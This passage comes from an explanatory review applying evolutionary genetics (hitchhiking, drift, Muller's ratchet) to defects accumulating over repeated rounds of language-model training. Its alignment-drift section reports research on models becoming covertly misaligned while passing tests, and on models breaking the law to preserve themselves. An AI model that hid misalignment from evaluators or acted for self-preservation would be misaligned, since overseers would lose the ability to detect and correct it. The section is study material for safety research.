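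The equation holds whatever causes the covariance. Hitchhiking, pleiotropy and a reward that favours the trait can all produce the same covariance, so we cannot identify the cause from the covariance alone. The equation also does not predict future changes. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for the change between one checkpoint and the next, because training can alter the covariance.

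### Keeping the best of several candidates

Developers also select at the end of a round, when the population consists of *k* candidate models. The winner's share rises from 1/*k* to one, and the shares of the others fall to zero. The covariance in the Price equation is then simply the winner's trait value minus the average of all the candidates. Its expected size follows from four quantities:

- *μ*, the average effect of a training run on an untracked property
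- *σ*, the standard deviation of that effect among candidates
- *ρ*, the correlation between the effect and the headline score
- *m*ₖ, the expected lead of the best of *k* scores over the average, in standard deviations

If scores and side effects follow a joint normal distribution, a candidate whose score is one standard deviation above average has a side effect that differs from the average by *ρσ*. The winner's score is *m*ₖ standard deviations above average, so the expected change in the untracked property is

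*μ* + *ρσm*ₖ

According to *Sampling with Costs* (2015), the expected maximum of a sample generally has no exact formula, but statistical software can give its value for normal distributions.

Suppose a round lowers the score for Portuguese spelling by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that candidates with better coding scores tend to lose more (*ρ* = −0.3). For eight candidates, *m*ₖ is 1.42, so the expected change is −0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.42, or about −0.41 points. About half of that drop comes from choosing the candidate with the best coding score. The table shows how the result depends on the number of candidates and the correlation.

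| Candidates, *k* | *m*ₖ | Change if *ρ* = −0.3 | Change if *ρ* = 0 | Change if *ρ* = +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| 8 | 1.42 | −0.41 | −0.20 | +0.01 |
| 32 | 2.07 | −0.51 | −0.20 | +0.11 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.58 | −0.20 | +0.18 |

When *ρ* is zero, selection adds nothing to the average loss, however many candidates the developers compare. The selected candidate carries all its side effects, but on average they are no worse than the other candidates'. This matches Good and Desai's result for mutations that do not affect fitness.

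A negative *ρ* can arise without pleiotropy. Candidates trained at a higher learning rate have larger weight changes, so they may gain more on the headline metric and also lose more elsewhere through separate changes. Choosing the highest score then tends to select the model that changed most. A positive *ρ* is also plausible, for example if some training runs went badly and damaged everything. In that case, comparing more candidates protects the untracked properties.

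Hitchhiking depends on the correlation with the measured score, which includes test noise. If half the variance in measured scores is noise, a correlation of −0.42 with true coding ability becomes only −0.3 with the measured score. A noisy test therefore weakens hitchhiking, but it also reduces what developers gain from comparing candidates.

### Defects too small for a test to detect

A loss of 0.41 points is far below what most tests can detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that it could have contained. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error of the score is

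√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error of a model's score is about 1.3 points. For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of questions, it is about 1.8 points, so a drop must reach 3.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. According to *evalci* (2026), a two-point gap between models is often within the noise even with a few thousand questions.

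Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides this noise into that from the choice of questions and that from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Lambert's figures for Olmo 3 include only the variation in answers, so they suit testing whether a score on one fixed test has changed. A conclusion that the underlying ability has declined must also account for the choice of questions.

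Developers can reduce both parts. If the two models answer the same questions, developers can take the difference between their scores on each question. Hard questions lower both scores, so their effect largely cancels out. In Miller's formula for this paired comparison, the standard error of the difference falls as the correlation between the two models' results across questions rises. In the example above, it falls from 1.8 points to 1.3 with a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.8 with a correlation of 0.8. Successive versions of one model should be more similar than unrelated models, so pairing suits a lineage especially well.

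Averaging several answers to each question reduces the remaining noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang finds that two models must typically differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or averaging. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Even these methods cannot reliably detect small losses in a single round. A drop must be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a drop of 0.41 points with paired answers and a correlation of 0.5 would take about 75,000 questions. But if the same loss occurred in each of ten rounds, the total would be 4.1 points, and about 750 questions would be enough. Comparing the latest model with the first one can therefore reveal a steady decline that would go undetected if each version were compared only with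 the previous one.

Rephrasing existing questions does less to help a test detect small changes than writing new ones, because answers to similar questions tend to be right or wrong together. Kaplan used six versions of each question but based the error estimates on the number of distinct questions. With 30 distinct questions, the smallest change the tests could reliably detect ranged from about 2.5 to 11 percentage points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many distinct questions.

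Even a precise test can miss some damage. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical examples, 75% of which contained harmful advice. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it turned down extra power about as often as after training on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. In a preliminary study, a single score averaged over seven kinds of behaviour also hid clear changes in two of them. A defect count therefore depends on the model's settings during the test as well as on the list of properties.

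### A simple model of the number of defects

The 50 properties from the earlier example can show how a count might grow. In each round, every intact property has a 5% chance of damage. If nothing repairs the damage, the expected number of defects after *t* rounds is

50 × (1 − 0.95^*t*)

which is about 20 after ten rounds. Later training may also restore some abilities, for example because new data happen to include Portuguese. If each round repairs a fifth of the existing defects, the expected count after ten rounds is only about 9. All these figures are an illustration and not an estimate for any real model.

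| Rounds | Expected defects without repair | Expected defects if each round repairs a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 9 |
| 20 | 32 | 10 |
| 50 | 46 | 10 |

Without repair, the defect count grows more slowly over time because fewer intact properties remain to be damaged. This is also one reason the ratchet slows in a finite genome. With repair, the count levels off at ten, where each round repairs two defects and adds two. Even a modest rate of repair therefore matters more over many rounds than a small change in the rate of damage. A lineage whose defect count has stopped rising may still be losing and regaining abilities in every round.

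Actual counts would vary around these averages. If the properties fail independently, a lineage would usually have between 13 and 27 defects after ten rounds without repair. If they fail in groups of five that share a cause, the average is still 20, but the standard deviation rises from about 3.5 to 7.8, so 30 defects in a single lineage would not be unusual.

Developers also can't tell much from the final count about how the defects arose. If damage occurs only in the three rounds with the largest gains, as might happen under hitchhiking, and each of those rounds damages 16% of the properties still intact, the expected total after ten rounds is again 20. About eight new defects would appear in the first of the three rounds, seven in the next and six in the last. Developers would have to test the intermediate checkpoints to distinguish this pattern from steady accumulation.

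Noise makes the defects harder to count. Suppose each of the 20 defects is a drop of two points, and the paired test has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the developers count only significant drops, they will find about seven of the 20 defects on average, and will wrongly count about one of the 30 intact properties as defective.

### Could models drift into misalignment?

On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Clymer and colleagues ask whether repeated changes could make an AI system misaligned, so that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This would be more serious than losing spelling or formatting skills. Under their "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests.

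Their main argument is an analogy with a warm pot in a cold room. Heat spreads out because there are many more ways for it to be scattered than concentrated in the pot. Similarly, an aligned model has a very specific arrangement of weights, so random changes should tend to make it less aligned. Tests can remove models that become visibly misaligned, but they miss hidden misalignment. In genetic terms, the tests are a form of selection, which is relaxed for hidden misalignment.

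Clymer and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. A model that is misaligned but passes every test also has a very specific arrangement of weights, so random changes should move models away from that state too. The hypothesis therefore also has to assume that many more possible models are covertly misaligned than aligned, that training can move models between the two groups without a loss of performance, and that long training tends to leave them in the larger group. Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these assumptions.

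They also simulated 10,000 AI agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step. Developers detected some of the misaligned agents and replaced them with aligned ones with the characteristics of agents still in the population. Alignment declined more and more slowly because the agents that changed fastest were replaced first. When few agents were stable at the start, much more hidden misalignment built up before the decline slowed. This protection depends on a varied population, and a company that continues from one checkpoint per round has far less variation to select from.

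Clymer and colleagues ran a small experiment, with mixed results. They trained an aligned version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters on ordinary instructions that neither encouraged nor discouraged alignment. They then gave it situations in which it could break the law to preserve itself, and found little change. In GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell again, which the hypothesis does not predict. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably wrong or the effect too slow to matter in practice, though they still consider it possible.

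One commenter replied that random damage would mostly undo fine-tuning. Developers make a model helpful and safe by fine-tuning a base model, so damage to that training should leave something like the base model. It might behave badly and incoherently, but it would be unlikely to acquire new goals. If training to complete tasks produced coherent bad behaviour, the commenter argued, the cause would be the training goal rather than drift. This matches the distinction between accumulated damage and a reward that favours the defect. Another commenter thought that misalignment grows with a model's capabilities rather than with the amount of fine-tuning.

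*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports that training on a narrow range of data often produces changes that further training easily reverses. If this alone determined what the coding model forgot, it would lose recently learned habits, such as keeping to a word limit, before older knowledge, such as historical dates.

The experiments with evolution strategies do not show that order. The largely random changes lowered scores for general knowledge in Hoy and colleagues' model and for common sense in Abdi and colleagues' model, although both abilities come mostly from the original training. Hoy and colleagues' model got better at following instructions, but the four tasks may have trained this ability, so the result does not refute the reply. It does show that random changes can damage abilities other than those added by fine-tuning.

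## Simulations and small self-training loops

In a simulation, researchers can set the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the amount of recombination, and record every change. The earliest relevant simulations come from computer search rather than language modelling.

### Hitchhiking in genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm is a search method modeled on evolution. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of 0s and 1s, and copies the highest-scoring ones most often. Some copies then exchange sections (crossover, a form of recombination), and a few bits flip at random (mutation).

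Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, designed test problems that should have suited genetic algorithms well. One version uses 64-bit strings divided into eight blocks of eight. A string earns eight points for each block of all 1s and nothing for an incomplete block. Crossover should quickly combine finished blocks from different strings. A hill climber, which changes a single string one bit at a time, should do badly because a block with seven 1s scores no more than a block with one.

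Mitchell, Holland and Forrest found the opposite in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* The genetic algorithm tested 61,334 strings on average before it found the best one. A hill climber that flipped one random bit at a time, and kept the new string if it scored at least as well, needed 6,179 tests.

Hitchhiking caused much of the delay. The first string to complete a block leaves many copies, and the 0s elsewhere in that string spread too. If the string has finished its first block but has three 0s in the second, soon nearly every string has the same three 0s. Crossover can't remove them because it only swaps identical sections, so the search has to wait for new mutations. The effect was strongest near the finished block, since crossover rarely separates neighbouring bits.

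These passengers are useless rather than harmful, because a 0 in an unfinished block doesn't lower the string's score. As with neutral mutations in a clonal population, hitchhiking should not raise their average number. It does damage by reducing variety, which leaves crossover without different strings to combine.

An ideal algorithm that saved each block as soon as it appeared would need only about 700 tests, according to a formula that Mitchell and colleagues derived. Nobody could use it in practice, because it would have to be given the correct blocks in advance. Mitchell and colleagues tried to get closer to it with weaker selection, a population of 2,000 and 24 spacer bits between blocks, which let crossover separate the blocks more easily. Hitchhiking fell considerably in preliminary runs. Spacers would not help a lineage of fine-tuned models, which has no crossover unless developers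 merge models.

Hitchhiking also makes it hard to work out which earlier changes were useful. Whitacre, Pham and Sarker (2006), in *Credit Assignment in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms*, credited each change according to how many of its descendants survived. But when an important change spread, all the changes before it spread too and received the same credit. They therefore removed credit from any change connected to the current population through only one later change. If developers keep one checkpoint per round, every earlier round is connected to the current model in this way, so a change's survival is no evidence that it was useful.

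### Drift in a chain of copies

Models that train on the output of earlier models gradually lose rare words, facts and styles, which researchers call model collapse. Gilestro explains it with a simple inheritance model that represents knowledge as a list of 1,000 items, each with some probability of appearing in a model's output. The parent model produces *n* samples, and the child model's probabilities are the frequencies in those samples. If an item with a probability of 1% happens to appear three times in 200 samples, its probability in the child is 1.5%.

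This is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. The population here consists of training examples, not models, so it can be very large even when developers keep only one model per round. When it is, drift is much weaker than in a lineage that passes through a single set of weights.

Gilestro measures diversity, *H*, as the probability that two random outputs are different items. Its expected value after *t* generations is

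*H*ₜ = *H*₀ × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

Two outputs of the child have a 1/*n* chance of tracing back to the same training sample, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two outputs of the parent. Diversity halves in about 138 generations with 200 samples per generation, and in about 35,000 generations with 50,000 samples.

Rare items disappear much sooner. An item expected to appear once in a sample has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Its probability in the child is then zero, so no later generation can produce it. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved that a word that appears *λ* times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−*λ*/*k*) chance of surviving *k* rounds. The table uses a more precise version of their result, for words that make up a small part of a large data set.

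| Appearances in the original data | Chance of surviving 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 86% |

The time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared at the start, so ten rounds of sampling alone would remove only very rare words.

Gilestro compares each permanent loss to a click of Muller's ratchet. In one simulation, a population's own reduced output became its standard for real data, and the population never recovered the missing items. But Gilestro notes, in a list of correspondences between genetics and AI, that the inheritance model reproduces only the ratchet's irreversibility and not its mutational mechanism. Unlike Haigh's model, the inheritance model has no harmful mutations and no selection between items. It shows drift, and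 the losses are permanent only because an exact copier cannot produce an item that is missing from the data it copies.

### Why the number of real examples matters

Suppose each generation also trains on *m* fresh examples of real data. Diversity then settles at

*H** × *m*(2*n* + *m* − 1) / (*n* + 2*nm* + *m*²)

where *H** is the diversity of the real data. If *m* is much smaller than *n*, this is approximately

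*H** × 2*m* / (2*m* + 1)

This result does not depend on *n*, the size of the rest of the training set. One real example per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, whether the model trains on 200 examples or two million.

We can see why by tracing two outputs back through the generations. In each generation, the chance that they come from the same earlier example, and are therefore identical, is about 1/*n*. The chance that one of them comes from a real example is about 2*m*/*n*, and in that case they are as likely to differ as two pieces of real data. The second event is 2*m* times as likely, so it happens first in 2*m* out of every 2*m* + 1 cases. A larger training set weakens drift, but it dilutes the real examples by the same factor. Conservation biologists similarly recommend one migrant per generation for small animal populations, whatever their size.

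Average diversity can remain high while rare items disappear. If an item makes up one in 10,000 real examples, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of containing it. Ten examples would almost never include it, although they would preserve 95% of the overall diversity. The survival of rare items also depends on which examples are chosen. Gilestro divided the items into ten topics and found that real data about one topic preserved about half of its rare items, while the same number of examples spread across all ten topics preserved 7%.

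### When training adds a bias

Neural networks don't copy frequencies exactly. When Gilestro repeated the process with small networks, those that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. A neural network can therefore sometimes recover an item after it has disappeared from the data.

An image generator had the opposite bias, toward its most common outputs. It began with 30 kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses) and produced only one after 15 generations. Adding about 10% real data in each generation preserved all 30. The simulation needed only about 5% to keep 95% of its diversity, so the count rule underestimates how much real data a biased learner needs.

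*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes repeated training as a random walk. The number of samples determines the step size, and the bias of the training method determines the direction. In the paper's simplest example, each model estimates the average of data generated by the last one. After *t* rounds with *n* samples each, the expected squared error is *t*/*n* times the variance of the data. The random error stays bounded only if the number of samples grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds, and a large bias requires even faster growth.

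With 50,000 samples per round, the typical random error after ten rounds is 1.4% of a standard deviation. A constant bias of 1% of a standard deviation per round would add up to 10%. A small bias can therefore do more damage than drift in a lineage with few rounds and large data sets.

Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, attribute the loss of rare words in language models to Wright–Fisher drift, but the decline of image models to selection. They repeatedly fine-tuned an image generator on its own pictures, restarting from the same pretrained model each time. The damage depended mainly on the guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. The pictures became blurry at low values and developed garish colours and repetitive patterns at high ones.

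Yoon and colleagues compare the setting to a breeder who chooses which animals reproduce. In their model, a high value keeps the 5% of pictures with the most fine detail, and a low value keeps the 30% with the least. The average level of detail then changes by a constant amount per iteration, while the variance settles at a fixed level. Drift alone would have no preferred direction and would gradually reduce the variance.

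The model fits the measurements well over six iterations, but the guidance scale does not determine the percentages, so the fit is only moderate evidence. The results with real data are a stronger argument against drift. Even when 90% of the training pictures were real, the measured difference from the original pictures doubled in six iterations. In Gilestro's simulation, that much real data would almost eliminate the effects of drift. The process is also closer to a reward that favours the defect than to hitchhiking, because selection acts directly on fine detail.

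### Language models that restart from the same base

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, studied two language models with about seven billion parameters each. In each of ten generations, they fine-tuned the same base model on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation's model, so that traits could pass between generations only through the data.

By the tenth generation, one of the models had kept 32% of the original diversity in the rarest quarter of its sentence constructions and 88% in the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four generations on average, while basic grammatical patterns lasted almost nine. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%, and "wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation.

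Drift alone is unlikely to explain losses this fast. By the formula used in the table above, a construction would have an even chance of disappearing within four rounds only if it appeared about twice in the original data. Rhetorical questions are almost certainly more common than that in 50,000 passages. The sampling settings also made common words more likely and excluded the least likely ones, which biased each generation against rare forms. The losses therefore probably came from both drift and bias, but mostly from bias.

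Guo and colleagues also tested two kinds of filter. They scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Discarding a random 30% of the passages left the final score almost unchanged, at 0.33. When another model selected the 70% of passages most useful for tasks such as answering questions and writing summaries, the final score was 0.48.

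The filter for usefulness also reduced the loss of irregular verbs from 43% to 15%, although none of the tasks tested verb forms. In the formula for choosing among candidates, this means that the selected score correlated positively with an unmeasured property. Selection can therefore protect unmeasured properties if text that does well on the measured tasks also tends to preserve them.

### Tiny models that copy themselves

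Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, bred very small language models that pass on a text instead of their weights. The text contains a program that trains the next model to write the same text, and copying errors act as mutations. Hintze followed three lineages, each with only one model at a time. At every step, the best of the tested offspring replaced its parent, even if the parent was better.

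One lineage carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France. Selection favoured accurate and efficient copying, regardless of whether the models could answer questions about the facts. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 fact lines contained errors, but the model still answered 84 questions correctly, so at least ten of the damaged lines must still have produced the right answer. Most of the errors were in the question rather than the answer.

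This means that each step damaged about 0.1% of the lines that were still intact. At that rate, half of the lines would contain errors after about 690 steps. Relaxed selection is the best explanation, because the lineage had no beneficial mutation for the errors to hitchhike with, and Muller's ratchet requires selection against the errors, which was absent.

Another lineage carried a short story that the models copied but never used. Two mutations deleted long stretches of it, shortening it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. A shorter text takes fewer resources to copy, and selection favored copying that used fewer resources. This is pleiotropy, because the same change damaged the story and improved the score.

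Hintze selected the third lineage only on its score in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1.0 in 107 steps. But at the second step, a mutation in the training program doubled the computation needed to make a copy, from 11.5 to 23.1 trillion calculations. The amount of computation played no part in selection, so nothing stopped the mutation from becoming permanent.

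Hintze calls this drift, but it could also be hitchhiking. Each step favoured whichever of the 20 offspring had the best game scores, and the lineage's score had already reached 0.8 by the eighth step. The harmful mutation may have spread because the offspring carrying it also played better. Hintze does not report whether they did, so the result shows how a serious defect can go unnoticed but not how this one spread.

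At step 97, another mutation damaged the part of the program that produced variation in the game strategy, so the models could no longer write three of the 12 letters used to encode the strategy. Selection on the current score could not detect this kind of damage, and the lineage still reached a perfect score ten steps later. However, it might have had trouble adapting to a different game.

### Random changes to inherited weights

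In another experiment, Hintze let models inherit their weights directly, with random changes. The models wrote both the program that copied their weights and the strategy for the block-catching game. A model that wrote a faulty program could not reproduce.

Hintze tested four mutation rates, each on 100 populations of 100 models with 10,761 weights per model. On average, about one weight changed per copy at the highest rate and one per 31 copies at the lowest. Average game scores rose from 50% to only 57–60%, even after up to 5,000 generations. The share of models that could reproduce fell, and fell faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out in what Hintze identifies as a mutational meltdown.

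Twelve populations at that rate survived because each independently developed a fault in the copying program that switched off mutation. Their models then copied themselves perfectly, so they stopped accumulating damage but could no longer improve.

The meltdown is the closest of these results to a ratchet in the strict sense. Random harmful changes kept arising in small populations without recombination, and selection opposed them but could not stop the decline. The effect of the mutation rate also fits the theory. If one in ten changes is harmful and reduces the chance of reproducing by 5%, Haigh's formula gives about 12 undamaged models per population at the highest rate and 94 at the lowest. The product *n*₀*s* would then be about 0.6 at the highest rate and 4.7 at the lowest, so the ratchet should click much more often at the highest rate.

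Hintze counted the models that could still reproduce, not the harmful changes in the least damaged ones, so the meltdown doesn't prove that the ratchet caused the decline. Game scores also improved somewhat, so some harmful changes may have hitchhiked with better strategies. To separate the two processes, researchers could repeat the experiment without rewarding the game score. If the least damaged model in each population still kept accumulating harmful changes, the ratchet would be the better explanation.

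## Controlled experiments on language models

Researchers can train a language model several times from the same starting point, changing only the data, the reward or the training method. Most of these experiments cover a single run of 20 to a few hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights, but a few follow a model through successive rounds of training.

### A habit that spread with correct answers

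Soubki and colleagues tested their idea of trait hitchhiking on a model with half a billion weights that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt gave four options and a hint, such as "My guess is B." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right during training, and trained one group of models without hints. They ran each condition with three random seeds, for 100 steps per run, with 16 new questions per step and eight answers to each question.

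They then measured hint-following on 512 other questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint suggested something else. A model that ignores hints scores zero, and one that always copies them scores one. A model that is merely bad at arithmetic also scores about zero, because its mistakes don't depend on the hint.

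| Hints that were correct in training | Reward for copying, compared with guessing | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | – | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 15 points lower | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | Equal | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 25 points higher | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 50 points higher | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 65 points higher | 2 of 3 |

Hint-following took over in five of the nine runs where at least half of the hints were correct, and in none of the other nine. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

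Hint-following fits Soubki and colleagues' broad definition of a hitchhiker, but it is not neutral, because it can earn the reward on its own. A model that copies hints with 90% accuracy earns the reward 90% of the time without doing any arithmetic. The habit became dominant only where copying earned more reward than guessing, so it spread at least partly because the reward favoured the defect itself. A better test of hitchhiking would follow a habit that cannot produce correct answers, such as an opening phrase that happens to be more common in good answers than in bad ones.

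Although the reward favours copying hints, four of the nine runs escaped the habit. Calculating the answer earns even more reward, and the models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly when no hint was present. Early luck may therefore decide which of the two strategies spreads. Once a model always copies, its eight answers to a question are the same and earn the same reward. The training method makes no adjustment when all eight rewards are equal, so a better strategy can no longer replace the habit. In this respect, the habit resembles a mutation that has reached fixation.

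### Internal features that soon stopped changing

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with two billion weights on school mathematics problems for 20 steps. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and followed 15 of them. Five were most active in correct answers, five were most active in wrong answers, and five had almost no relation to correctness. The researchers trained only the layers after the point where they measured the features, so the features of any given answer stayed the same. A feature's average could change only because the model gave some answers more often than before.

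Features linked to correct answers generally became more active, and those linked to wrong answers became less active. Both groups levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. The unrelated features ended close to their starting levels.

The levelling off probably occurs because selection needs variation. If a feature becomes about equally active in rewarded and unrewarded answers, its covariance with the change in the answers' probability falls to about zero. More training then doesn't change the feature's average activity, even if the model is still learning. Such side effects would build up early in a round and then level off. But the researchers did not identify what the features represented, so the result is about internal changes in general, not defects.

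The Price equation's estimates closely matched the measurements in both experiments. Its final estimates of hint-following, averaged over the seeds in each condition, were within 0.016 of the measured values on a scale from zero to one. For the internal features, the correlation between estimated and measured step-to-step changes was 0.98. Because the equation holds whatever causes the changes, these figures show only that the researchers sampled enough answers to estimate its terms well.

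### Counting losses and gains

Soubki and colleagues chose the traits before training began. To find unexpected losses, researchers have to compare a model's performance on many questions or abilities before and after training.

The question-by-question method of Harmon and colleagues also gives a limit on how much a model can forget. Suppose a model scores 40% on questions with four options. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows only 20% of the answers and guesses another 20% correctly. It can forget the answers to at most 20 questions in every 100. A small loss on a hard test may therefore only mean that the model knew few of the answers beforehand.

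A small decline in correct answers is hard to interpret without separate counts of losses and gains. *Piccolo* (Ling, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes about 600 experimental runs, largely directed by AI agents, to develop models that choose between given options. The developers tracked answers to 341 fixed questions about data processing and agent workflows. The number of correct answers rose by 78 in an earlier stage of training and fell by 13 in a later one, even though the average distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones kept shrinking. This can happen when a model becomes more confident in answers that were already right while it narrowly gets others wrong.

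The gain of 78 is too large to be chance, but the loss of 13 could be. If *n* answers change and each is equally likely to improve or get worse, the net change has a standard deviation of √*n*. A net loss of 13 would therefore be within the usual range of chance if 44 or more answers had changed. Thirteen losses with no gains would be much stronger evidence of damage than 60 losses with 47 gains, though both give a net loss of 13.

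Training on specialised material damages different models in different ways. *CapTrack* (2026) compares abilities and habits before and after further training in areas such as law. Supervised fine-tuning reduced general-knowledge scores by 4.3% in Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma models, mainly because of lower results on mathematics and coding tests, while Qwen models stayed stable. Preference training largely preserved this knowledge. Performance in other languages fell mainly in Llama and Qwen models and hardly changed in Gemma. Larger models did not consistently degrade less. These differences resemble the way a mutation can have different side effects in different genomes. A list of defects from one model may therefore be a poor guide to another.

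Training can weaken a skill close to the one it improves. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics made a model with 14 billion weights better at the kind of problems it trained on. But the training lowered the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 45.8% to 22.2% when it reasoned at length before answering. That run adjusted all the weights, while runs that trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model, avoided such a loss. The runs also differed in model size or training objective, so the comparison does not prove that adjusting all the weights was the cause.

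### Do random changes cause more forgetting?

Evolution strategies are the closest match to mutation among the methods researchers have used on full-sized language models. Abdi and colleagues found that evolution strategies caused much more forgetting than GRPO in two models with between 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights. The two methods scored within three to four percentage points of each other on the training tasks, so a much larger gain on those tasks does not explain the extra forgetting.

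Abdi and colleagues attribute it to larger changes spread across more of the weights. Hoy and colleagues cite two other findings that may explain why GRPO preserves old skills. First, forgetting tends to increase with the difference between the trained and original models' answer probabilities. Second, GRPO learns from answers the model itself produces, so its updates mostly make existing answers more or less common. Random changes to the weights are not tied to what the model already does in this way, and can disturb behaviour that never appears during training.

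The result does not hold for every ability, since Hoy and colleagues found the opposite for instruction-following in their larger model. Results also depend on the settings. Abdi and colleagues' comparison slightly favoured GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle, but an earlier study found that evolution strategies clearly outperformed GRPO on the same puzzle. The evidence suggests that random changes usually do more damage to old knowledge, but it comes from only a few models and tests.

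Evolution strategies also differ from clonal evolution because they combine the changes from many copies at each step, which is closer to recombination than to keeping only the best copy. These experiments therefore show what happens when many random changes build up under weak selection, but they do not test Muller's ratchet directly.

### Rounds with different goals

Successive rounds of fine-tuning can quickly damage old skills if the training goal changes. *ACLArena* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematics, web search, online shopping tasks and instruction-following, in that order. Each ability peaked in its own stage and declined afterwards. On one search test, the score fell from 45.2 to 14.6 as soon as the shopping stage began, then recovered to 33.5 in the final stage. The score on a retail test fell much less, from 34.0 to 29.6. During the shopping stage, scores for competition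 mathematics and instruction-following also fell to the original model's level or below.

Most of the loss in search came in a single stage, and more than half of it disappeared in the next, although that stage taught instruction-following. These losses do not look like a slow build-up of small faults, and an average loss per round would describe them badly.

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) reports a similar reversal over three rounds of 20 steps each. A model scored 50.4 on a question-answering test in Indian languages after the first round, which rewarded answers a program could check. The second round used another model's judgement as the reward, and the score fell to 17.7. In the third, the developers trained the model to imitate its first-round checkpoint, and the score rose to 47.1.

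Part of the fall may reflect a change in style. The score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so it penalises unnecessary words, and the third model's answers were still longer than the first's. Even so, the recovery shows that a large loss can be reversed. It required a saved copy of the undamaged model, and a clonal population cannot keep a copy of its undamaged genome in this way.

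### Ten rounds on the same task

A change of goal cannot explain losses when a model is repeatedly trained on the same task. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, traces concern about such training to Wu and colleagues, who described "self-improvement reversal" in 2024. They found that repeated post-training increased the share of problems that models solved at the first attempt. But the models' answers became less varied, they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and their gains came more from easy problems than from hard ones. Both the ratchet and hitchhiking are meant to explain this pattern, in which a headline metric rises while the model gets worse in other ways.

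Lin proposes a simple formula for such losses. Suppose developers accept any change that improves the headline metric, and that these changes lower some other ability by an average of *μ* points per round. After *T* rounds, the expected change in that ability is

−*μT*

Here *μ* includes both the average side effect of training and any extra loss from choosing by the headline metric. The formula is linear because this assumes that every round does the same average damage, whatever happened before, and that nothing repairs it. The formula cannot hold forever, since a test score cannot fall below zero, and it does not identify a cause.

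In one of Lin's experiments, by contrast, a model with seven billion weights trained on competitive programming problems for 200 steps, with a reward for each correct program. The main metric, the share of problems it solved, rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero.

Lin then trained models with three and seven billion weights in chains of ten rounds, with 20 steps per round. In the basic version, each round continued from the last one, with no choice between candidates. The next table shows the average share of problems the larger model solved at the end of each round. REINFORCE is a basic form of reinforcement learning. The GRPO chains began from the same first round.

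| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 19% | 15% | 11% | 22% | 22% | 23% | 15% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| GRPO | 19% | 13% | 17% | 18% | 28% | 26% | 21% | 24% | 17% | 21% |

A straight line fitted to the REINFORCE results falls by about 0.4 points per round, and one fitted to the GRPO results rises by about 0.5. Both trends are small compared with the changes of up to 11 points between consecutive rounds. The model started at about 25%, so much of the loss was already present after the first round, and the next nine rounds did not steadily add to it.

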